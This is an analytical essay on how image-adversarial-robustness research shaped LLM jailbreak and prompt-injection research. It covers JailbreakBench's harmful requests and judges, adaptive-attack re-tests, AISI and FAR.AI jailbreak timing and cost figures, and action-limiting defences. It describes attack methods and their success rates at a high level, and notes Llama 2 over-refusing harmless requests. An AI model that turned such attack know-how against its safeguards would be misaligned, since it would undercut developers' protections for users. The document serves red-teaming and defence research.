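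Eric Wong trained under both presenters of the 2018 tutorial. *Curriculum Vitae* (Wong, 2025) lists a doctorate under Kolter from 2015 to 2020, then two years as a postdoctoral researcher under Mądry. Wong's papers from those years include work on provable defences, faster adversarial training and robustness to several kinds of perturbation. Wong joined Penn in 2022 and helped write PAIR and SmoothLLM the following year. The title of a 2023 keynote, "Adversarial Prompting: Return of the Adversarial Example", suggests that Wong saw adversarial prompting as a continuation of the earlier research on adversarial examples.

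Robey made the same move within a single doctorate. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has three chapters on perturbations, four on data that differ from the training data, and three on jailbreaks. Kolter and Wong sat on the thesis committee, and Kolter then supervised Robey's postdoctoral work. The acknowledgements thank no course or tutorial, but this is weak evidence against their influence because few people would think to thank a tutorial.

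Carlini and Tramèr were best known in this field for breaking image defences. Tramèr presented his and his colleagues' study of 13 broken defences at a USENIX conference in August 2020. Three years later, he and Carlini helped write *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, the paper that Harvard's students read.

Andrew Ilyas, who helped revise Mądry's MIT notes and worked on the experiment with mislabelled dogs and cats, also began with adversarial examples but took a different direction. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Andrew Ilyas*, Ilyas reports now focusing on making AI systems more predictable.

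With these careers, researchers could have carried methods from one subject to the other without any teaching. Kolter, Wong and Carlini can't have got their habits from the tutorial, because Kolter taught it and the other two had already published on adversarial examples. The tutorial could more plausibly have influenced Robey, who started the doctorate in August 2018, four months before it, according to Robey's CV. But Robey could also have learned the subject from advisers or papers.

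### What courses took from the 2018 tutorial

A picture of a pig misclassified as an airliner in course materials is poor evidence that the teacher used the tutorial. Mądry and colleagues included the picture, the min-max formula and Danskin's theorem in their MIT lecture in March 2018, nine months before the tutorial. Their notes recommend the tutorial as extra reading, but they must have added this in a later revision. Better evidence would be an explicit credit, or wording, numbers or mistakes copied from the tutorial.

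Gu credits the tutorial most clearly, in slides from 2021 that reuse its outline, its three commandments and its three approaches to the inner maximisation. On the title slide, Gu gives the web address of Kolter and Mądry's notes and writes "Based on ICML 2018 tutorial", although the tutorial was at NeurIPS.

In the first lecture of *Trustworthy ML*, a course at the University of Southern California, Sharan (2025) credits the notes for the pig and for a picture of FGSM results. The lecture also includes an uncredited table of results on MNIST digits, in which three of the four error rates (1.1%, 0.9% and 2.6%) match the notes' experiment after rounding. Sharan puts them beside an algorithm that trains on FGSM examples, but Kolter and Mądry trained their network on PGD examples. If the numbers do come from the notes, a student would wrongly attribute the results of PGD training to FGSM training,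 which is the weaker method.

Gokhale's *Robustness of Neural Networks*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, shows the pig with the tutorial's exact percentages, its factor of 0.005 and its note that the noise is "NOT random". The slide cites research papers going back to 2004 but not the tutorial. The wording almost certainly comes from Mądry's slides, perhaps through another talk that used them.

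Other teachers connect image attacks with jailbreaks without visibly drawing on the tutorial. At the University of Idaho, Vakanski (2024) compares images with text in *Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*. Small changes to pixels can be measured with a norm and don't change a picture's meaning, but a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Students then presented the 2023 paper that Kolter co-wrote and a paper on prompt injection.

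Park's *AI Security*, slides for a course at POSTECH in South Korea, covers classifiers, then language models, then agents. Park's rule is that a perturbation should not change a classifier's label or a language model's safe response. Near the end, Park shows the min-max formula and labels the maximisation "red teaming" (attack) and the minimisation "blue teaming" (defence). The formula still limits each coordinate of the perturbation to ε, although the jailbreaks earlier in the lecture have no such limit.

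| Year | Course | Trace of the tutorial | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | MIT, Science of Deep Learning | Further reading, added later | No |
| 2021 | Gu's lecture | Credit; outline, commandments and methods | No |
| 2024 | Penn, Trustworthy Machine Learning | Credit on eight slides of one lecture | Yes, in Robey's guest lecture |
| 2024 | Idaho, Adversarial Machine Learning | None in the comparison of images and text | Yes |
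| After autumn 2024 | Maryland, Baltimore County, Neural Networks | Same figures and wording, no credit | Not in this lecture |
| 2025 | Southern California, Trustworthy ML | Credit for pictures; probably also results | Not in this lecture; a week on AI safety at the end |
| 2026 | POSTECH, AI Security | Same formula, no credit | Yes |

Only the Penn course both credits the tutorial and teaches jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues had released PAIR and SmoothLLM in October 2023, four months before the guest lecture, so the course passed on a connection that researchers had already made. Its students may have used that connection later, but the syllabus is not evidence either way.

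### JailbreakBench: requests, stored prompts and a judge

The most detailed evidence of this link is the benchmark *JailbreakBench*, in which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers measured jailbreaks in incompatible ways and often withheld their prompts or code. Five of its 12 authors had also written *RobustBench*, a ranking of robust image classifiers: Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko, Vikash Sehwag, Edoardo Debenedetti and Nicolas Flammarion. The JailbreakBench website builds on RobustBench's code. The other authors include Robey, Wong and Tramèr, and the acknowledgements thank Kolter for feedback.

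JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, called behaviours, in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are original and the rest come from earlier collections. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart is for information about businesses that have illegally misused donations. A defence that blocks every mention of charity fraud would wrongly block the harmless request too.

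For each attack, the benchmark also stores "artifacts", which are the prompts, the model's replies, the judge's verdicts and details such as the number of queries. Other researchers can use these to recheck a result, even with a different judge. Publishing working prompts is risky, but Chao and colleagues argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines offer most of the same information, and that developers can train models on the prompts. They also sent the prompts to leading AI companies before publishing them.

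To choose a judge, three experts labelled 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority vote became the correct answer. Chao and colleagues added 100 harmless examples and tested six candidates:

| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
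| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

JailbreakBench uses Llama-3-70B as its judge because the model did about as well as GPT-4 and anyone can download it, so the judge won't change when a company updates a product. People who submit an attack or defence may not use this judge while developing it, because a search that relies on a judge also keeps the results that the judge wrongly accepts.

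The error rates don't apply equally to every model. If Llama-3-70B wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless replies everywhere, it would almost always flag at least one reply in 100. Yet it counted no successes for PAIR against Llama 2. Plain refusals are presumably easy to judge, and most of the mistakes must come from less obvious replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, whose abstract is on Mila's page *Leo Schwinn*, makes the related criticism that the usual ways of validating such judges don't account for how much replies vary between models and attacks.

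### How JailbreakBench differs from RobustBench

| | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on changes** | Fixed, such as 8/255 per colour value | None on the prompt's length or wording |
| **Attacker's knowledge** | White-box | White-box, black-box or transfer, as the submitter states |
| **Standard attack** | AutoAttack | None |
| **Test of success** | The correct label | Llama-3-70B as judge |
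| **Randomised defences** | Not allowed | Allowed |
| **Check on usefulness** | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Refusals of harmless requests |

JailbreakBench doesn't let an attacker edit the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or write the beginning of the model's reply.

RobustBench fixes the attack and ranks models, whereas JailbreakBench fixes the requests and the judge, and compares both attacks and defences. JailbreakBench's design seems sensible for a young field with no equivalent of AutoAttack. But it makes scores harder to interpret, because a low score may mean either that a defence works or that nobody has attacked it properly.

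Chao and colleagues write that a proper test of a defence needs adaptive attacks, citing the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues. But for their first results, they tested their own set of defences with prompts found by attacking the undefended models, which they call "possibly the simplest type of evaluation". The best attack combined a hand-written template with random search and succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4. SmoothLLM reduced this to 56%, and Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, reduced it to 10%. An attack designed against either defence might do much better, and Chao and colleagues hoped that others would build one.

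The choice of requests and judge can also change a result. In Robey's lecture, the garbled-character attack succeeded 52% of the time on Llama 2, but in JailbreakBench the same type of attack succeeded on 3% of requests. The benchmark's authors think their requests were harder than in earlier tests and their judge more conservative. Llama 2 also refused more than 60 of the 100 harmless requests, compared with 9 for Vicuna, so some of Llama 2's apparent robustness came from refusing too much.

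Within two months of JailbreakBench's release, Google's Gemini team and several academic groups had used parts of it. The benchmark is now old for this field. Its Hugging Face page lists the last update to the requests as September 2024, and the Stanford AIMS database marks the benchmark as saturated.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a newer ranking based on the attacker's costs. FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Measuring cost in dollars gives attackers something like the common budget that Brau and Mura found lacking.

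JailbreakBench is good evidence that image research shaped jailbreak research, because it reuses code from image research and cites a rule about adaptive attacks from a paper written as a tutorial. But Tramèr co-wrote both papers and carried the rule from one to the other, so the citation doesn't show that a reader learned the rule from the tutorial and applied it to jailbreaks.

### Other explanations for the carryover

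The simplest explanation is that researchers changed topic and kept their methods. This fits Wong, Robey, Carlini, Tramèr and the five authors from RobustBench. If it is right, people from other backgrounds should approach jailbreaks differently, and the ACL tutorials offer some support for this. Their instructors came largely from language processing and mostly taught catalogues of threats. But the tutorials also had a different audience and covered broader subjects, so background may not be the reason.

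A second possibility is that computer security already worked this way. Wong spent 2012 to 2015 at CERT, a software-security programme in Pittsburgh, analysing security reports and building a tool to find vulnerabilities in code. Florian Tramèr's MATS profile lists computer security, cryptography and the security of machine learning among his interests. Park compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. That comparison comes from web security, not from work on altered images.

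Jailbreak researchers' habits of stating what an attacker knows and expecting attackers to adapt could come from computer security. Writing a jailbreak as a maximisation problem and having a white-box attacker follow the gradient of a loss seem more likely to come from machine learning. Kolter and Mądry's tutorial taught both of these practices, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues had already set out the min-max formula in a 2017 paper, and a researcher could have learned it there.

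Conferences and prizes may also have encouraged people to continue. RobustBench cites a count of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, many of which gave other researchers a defence to break or an attack to stop. Wong's paper on provable defences won "Best Defense Paper" at a NeurIPS workshop in 2017. In 2024, a NeurIPS workshop on adversarial machine learning named Robey a rising star, a few months after Robey finished the thesis on both images and jailbreaks. Such rewards could explain why attack and defence papers are so common, but not why two benchmarks share code or a rule about adaptive attacks.

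The movement of researchers from image robustness to jailbreak research best explains the documented cases, though security training also influenced some of them. A tutorial would matter most to someone who had no adviser in the field and learned the subject from free notes. Such people are also the least likely to leave a record of that influence, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that tutorials had no effect.

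### How to measure a tutorial's effect

Nobody seems to have measured whether tutorials change what researchers study or how they test it. The closest evidence is Harvard's course survey, which had no comparison group.

A better study could use an oversubscribed summer school. The organisers would randomly assign students to two classes of equal length. One class would learn image attacks, adversarial training and adaptive evaluation before it reached jailbreaks. The other would study jailbreaks from the start, as failures of refusal training. Afterwards, every student would have a week to evaluate the same unfamiliar jailbreak defence. Graders who didn't know which class a student had taken would check whether the student stated a threat model, designed an attack for that defence and measured the judge's errors.

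If 30% of the second class would design an adaptive attack and the image material raised this to 50%, the study would need about 90 students in each class for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Effects on careers would be much harder to detect. If 5% of students would otherwise publish on jailbreaks within three years and the image material doubled that share, the study would need about 430 students in each class. Harvard's course had about 70 students, so several schools would have to take part.

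A cheaper study could search public code from jailbreak projects for mistakes copied from Kolter and Mądry's notes, such as the wrong step size and the undefined function, or for the notes' unusual variable names. This could identify people who had used the notes, and the researchers could then interview them about what they had learned from the notes and what they would have done without them. The search would miss anyone who corrected the code or took only ideas from the notes, and people can't reliably say what they would have done otherwise.

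## Whether the attack-then-defend framing suits language models

Even if tutorials did carry habits from image robustness into jailbreak research, those habits may not suit language models. Some of the strongest doubts come from Carlini and Tramèr, who wrote much of the advice on testing image defences. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, an ICML position paper with no new experiments, they and their co-authors Rando and Zhang (2026) argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. They regard even small-norm image robustness as largely unsolved after a decade.

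### Harder to define

Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to change a language model itself, as well as send it any prompt. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it or delete parts of it. This threat model makes sense for a language model because the attacker wants particular information and doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else. It would be pointless for an image classifier, since the attacker could simply train it to be wrong.

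Their clearest example of a problem that has lost its precise definition is machine unlearning. It began as the task of removing one data point from a model so that nobody could distinguish the result from a model that had never been trained on it. This task has exact solutions. Developers of language models now want to remove a whole topic, such as dangerous biology, while keeping related virology. They have no list of the training texts that contain the topic and no agreement on what it includes. Membership inference has a similar difficulty. A model that can recount the plot of a Harry Potter novel may have been trained on the book, or only on web pages about it.

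Rando and colleagues check six research areas against seven such difficulties. Poisoning has all seven and membership inference has three. They count defining success as a difficulty for prompt injection too. This seems harsh, because they also say the attacker's goal is often clear. For example, a test can check whether an agent sent an email it should not have. In this respect, prompt injection is closer to the pig-and-airliner example than a jailbreak is, and the attack-then-defend framing fits it better.

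### Harder to solve

Automated attacks on image classifiers beat human attackers because they can follow the gradient of a well-defined loss. But Rando and colleagues report that people still found the worst inputs for language models, and that gradient-based search over tokens did little better than random search.

The two best defences for image models are adversarial training, which needs a strong attack that runs automatically during training, and certification, which needs a limited set of perturbations. Without such an attack or a limited set, developers of language models train on attacks they already know about, put classifiers around the model or randomly alter its input. Rando and colleagues say that nobody can analyse the security of the resulting systems in a well-defined way.

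Models meant to stay safe after retraining are even harder to evaluate. The evaluator has to search over the model's parameters, which often have 1,000 times as many dimensions as an input, and has more settings to get wrong.

The claim about human attackers rests on research from 2024 and may be going out of date. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, even in the best-defended systems. This is bad for the security of those systems, but it could help evaluation, which has lacked a strong automatic attack, though one technique doesn't yet give language models an equivalent of PGD.

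### Harder to evaluate

Automatic judges make errors, and Rando and colleagues point out that people who aren't experts can't reliably tell whether harmful-looking instructions would work. Evaluation is also harder because companies change commercial products without announcing it. A careful poisoning experiment needs a second model trained from scratch on clean data, and one training run for a large model can cost millions of dollars.

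Carlini made the same point from his own experience in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said he could find out in two days whether a new image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language-model defence. He allowed that text might be easier to defend, since an attacker has far fewer possible changes to choose from than with an image. Somebody might therefore build a good defence and be unable to show that it is good.

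### From "harder" to "not making any progress"

The first version of the position paper, from February 2025, had the milder title "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". The body of the 2026 version is nearly the same.

The new title goes further than the text supports. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, which is roughly what the presenters of the ICML 2025 tutorial claimed, but they say worst-case security has "barely improved". They also argue that poor evaluation makes progress hard to track. If so, it is also hard to be sure that there has been none. A more defensible title would say that nobody has demonstrated much progress in worst-case security.

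Their advice is also less radical than the title. They want each paper to say whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding. When a paper studies a real vulnerability, a demonstration on a loosely defined problem can be worthwhile if the harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend formal problems of limited scope, as small-norm robustness was for images. One could, for example, limit a jailbreak to a prefix of fixed length. This keeps the attack-then-defend framing and tries to restore the conditions it needs. They acknowledge that the same strategy left the image problem unsolved, but they think a field that can't solve narrow problems is unlikely to solve broad ones.

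### Schwinn's simpler problems

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached a similar diagnosis independently in the same month and spent more of their paper on remedies. They start from a general definition of how badly an attacker can disturb a model:

δ*(x) = maximum over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

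Here f is the model, C(x) is the set of allowed versions of the input x, and d measures how much the output has changed. In earlier research, C(x) was a small region around an image, and d only had to register whether the label had changed. Attackers usually had full access to the model, and standard attacks were fairly reliable. For a chatbot, C(x) contains every possible text, attackers can often only query the model, and there is no good choice of d. For example, "take this with alcohol" and "never take this with alcohol" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings.

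Schwinn and colleagues argue that current tests do not separate what a model ought to refuse from whether an attacker can change its behaviour. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's requests are for copyrighted text and the rest are for dangerous help. Under attack, Model A gives dangerous help 5% of the time, but it always supplies copyrighted text because its developer never trained it to refuse. Model B complies with 15% of each kind of request. The attack success rate is 29% for A and 15% for B, so B looks safer, although A gives dangerous help only a third as often.

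Their first remedy is to study one simple kind of harm at a time. A researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. Success on this test would reveal little about dangerous biology, but two groups could at least compare their results.

A second remedy is to give attacks a target known to be reachable. The developer trains a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase, and the attack has to find a prompt that releases the key. If it fails, the attack is at fault, because a working prompt exists. For images, Carlini and others had similarly recommended trying the attack on a model known to be weak.

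Such a check is badly needed because an older one no longer works. For images, if an attack failed even with no limit on its changes, that was a warning that the test was broken. Schwinn and colleagues point out that unlimited automatic attacks often fail on language models, so failure no longer shows that the test is broken. But the hidden phrase needs careful design. A phrase of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10¹⁴ possibilities, and no search would succeed if the model gave no sign of a near miss. Real jailbreaks may be much more numerous and easier to approach gradually, in which case an attack that can find the phrase might not be able to find them.

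The remaining proposals concern research practice. Schwinn and colleagues want academics to work mainly on models that anyone can download, and companies to keep fixed versions of their products available to researchers for guaranteed periods. They also want public rankings with shared code, and they want reviewers to discourage attacks that nobody else can run.

The tutorials and notes give a fair account of the main objection, that simplified problems become less like real threats. Image defences that did well against small-norm attacks failed under changes of colour or weather. Attackers will also face a product with filters and monitoring around the model, and may find weaknesses that exist only in the combination. But researchers who study the whole product may not be able to tell which part of it worked. Both kinds of research seem necessary, and the dispute is mostly about how much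 of each academics should do.

### What the 2025 re-test says about teaching

Re-tests of published defences had exposed many failures in image research, but Schwinn and colleagues predicted that they would be rare for language models because they cost too much. Eight months later, in October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported that adaptive attacks had defeated most of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90%. The re-test went ahead despite the prediction, but its authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the prediction was partly right about who could do such work.

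The result of the 2025 re-test looks like those of 2018 and 2020 for image defences. The inventors of the newer defences may never have learned the earlier advice, or they may have learned it and not followed it. The advice was available, but a newcomer who relied on the reading lists of the NAACL 2024 tutorial or the Penn course could have missed it. The re-test can't show which explanation is right, because it examined the defences and not what their inventors had learned.

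An example in Carlini's talk shows that knowing the rules isn't enough. He re-tested an image defence from a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures, and its accuracy rose to about 100% under the inventors' own attack. An attack that improves accuracy is obviously broken, but the inventors had explained the result away in print. When Carlini changed one character of the code, accuracy fell to about 5%.

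A third possibility is a lack of resources. A student may accept that a language-model defence must be tested with an adaptive attack, but lack the computing power or experienced attackers to make a good one. If this is the main obstacle, a procedure that a small group can carry out will help more than another lecture on the principle. Most of the researchers whose defences were re-tested in 2020 had at least attempted an adaptive attack, which also suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation.

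The re-test also provides the best reply to criticism of the framing. The paper's title refers to the order of play in Kolter and Mądry's min-max formula, where the attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack. Testing a defence on a fixed list of prompts reverses that order, and the formula implies that a good score on such a test is weak evidence that the defence will withstand an attacker who has seen it. So the framing predicted the failures, and researchers had applied it incorrectly.

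That reply supports using the framing to test defenses. It is less convincing as a case for using the framing to build them, because the same formula requires the defender to train against the worst attack, and nobody can reliably find that attack for language models.

### Wrong threat model, weak evaluation or wrong goal

Critics of this research often merge three complaints that call for different remedies: the wrong threat model, weak evaluation and the wrong goal. A bank testing a chatbot that can answer questions and move money could make any of these mistakes. Its testers would have the wrong threat model if they assumed an attacker who can edit the model's parameters, when customers can only type. Their evaluation would be weak if they assumed the right attacker but tried only 100 old prompts from the internet. They might also test thoroughly and make the chatbot almost impossible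 to provoke into rudeness, while the bank's losses come from unauthorised transfers. Better attacks wouldn't help in that case if they still aimed only to make the chatbot rude.

| Complaint | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threat model | Real attackers have different access, skill or money | Change what the tester may do |
| Weak evaluation | A stronger attack succeeds under the same rules | Attack harder, and check the judge |
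| Wrong goal | The defence passes its test and the harm continues | Protect something else, or redesign the system |

The 2025 re-test is evidence that the defences were poorly evaluated. It doesn't show that they used the wrong threat model, or that a defence able to survive the new attacks would be worthless. The practitioners who told Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers don't compute gradients were criticising the threat model. Rando and colleagues make all three criticisms at different points, which is one reason their paper is hard to answer as a whole.

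Carlini ended his talk by urging alignment researchers to make sure the adversarial-example problem isn't part of the problem they are trying to solve, "because if it is, you're going to lose". He thought a safety plan that works only if a model never errs on any input would face every problem that image researchers failed to solve. Schulhoff co-wrote the re-test but goes further in one respect, arguing in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that most people should stop doing offensive research on AI systems.

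Looking for the worst case is still useful when no attacker exists. Carlini argued that if someone trying to make a model fail can't do it, the model won't fail by chance either. But a model that is unlikely to fail by chance can still fail under attack, as when a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture of a pig makes a classifier label it an airliner.

### Attacks that cost more

A defence that can be broken may still be useful if breaking it takes long enough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and over seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

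The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) described one model that resisted for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies resisted for between about 30 minutes and five hours. Models with downloadable weights were much easier to break, because an attacker can remove the safeguards and nobody can repair a copy that has already been downloaded.

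More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack contest, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Davies attributed the gains in robustness mainly to targeted investment, such as extra training and separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges. AISI also regularly applies the attack-then-defend framing by working with companies to find attacks, report them and help fix them.

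Strong systems could still be broken in 2026. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The fall from seven hours to six does not show a decline in robustness, because the systems and the subject were different.

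*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks four models by how much it costs to attack them. FAR.AI's testers ran the same toolkit against each model and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. They spent $58 to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area, but found no universal jailbreak for less than $14,000 on the two strongest models. Every weakness they found was of a known type that other companies already defended against. This supports the view that the attack-then-defend framing is sound but sometimes poorly practised, at least for the weaker products.

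A tester who finds a jailbreak in seven hours has shown that seven hours can be enough, but somebody luckier or more skilled might need only one. The "40 times" figure therefore compares two upper limits on the time needed. FAR.AI's $14,000 applies only to attackers who use its toolkit, and the testers say that expertise multiplied the number of working attacks on some models by about ten. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and expected attackers to keep improving along with defenders.

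The effort needed to find an attack also differs from the effort needed to use it. If one expert spends seven hours finding an attack and shares it with 100 people, the average time spent is about four minutes per person. A company can raise that average by noticing the attack and blocking it before many people use it. This suggests that tests should measure how quickly a company repairs a weakness as well as how hard it is to find.

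Rando and colleagues could accept most of this evidence, because every system still fails in the worst case. But worst-case success is a yes-or-no measure, so a defence that takes 10 minutes to break scores the same as one that takes seven hours. Schwinn and colleagues allow for the difference by including the attacker's computing effort in their threat model. AISI argues that the difference matters because delay gives society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widespread, a period it calls an "adaptation buffer".

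### Limiting harm when the model fails

Another option is to design the system so that a successful attack on the model can't do much damage. This differs from adding more filters, though people call both "system-level" defences. Rando and colleagues accept that complicated layers of filters have protected users, but worry that these layers make rigorous testing harder and encourage companies to rely on secrecy.

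A limit on the model's actions works without recognising the attack. Suppose an assistant reads a user's email and may send messages only to people in the address book, with a separate program enforcing the rule. A hidden instruction may take over the model completely and still be unable to send the user's files to a stranger. If A is the set of actions that the program permits, then

maximum over prompts of harm(action) ≤ maximum over a in A of harm(a)

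The right-hand side has no term for the model or the prompt, so the designer gets a worst-case guarantee of the kind certification gives for images, without analysing a neural network or defining a distance between texts. Carlini followed similar reasoning at Harvard in proposing to separate the model that reads a document from the one that acts. It also fits Carlini's advice about goals, because the plan no longer requires the model to be right on every input.

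The guarantee is only as good as the list of permitted actions. The assistant could still send an embarrassing file to a colleague in the address book. Forbidding attachments would remove that risk but make the assistant less useful, and users asked to approve every message may click without reading. The enforcing program can also have ordinary security flaws.

Limits on actions work better against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. An agent's harmful act usually passes through a tool that a program can restrict, whereas a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon does the harm by producing the text. The designer can't exclude that text from the allowed actions without deciding which explanations are dangerous, and that requires a judge. A downloaded model may have no surrounding system to enforce limits, since the person running it chooses what to connect.
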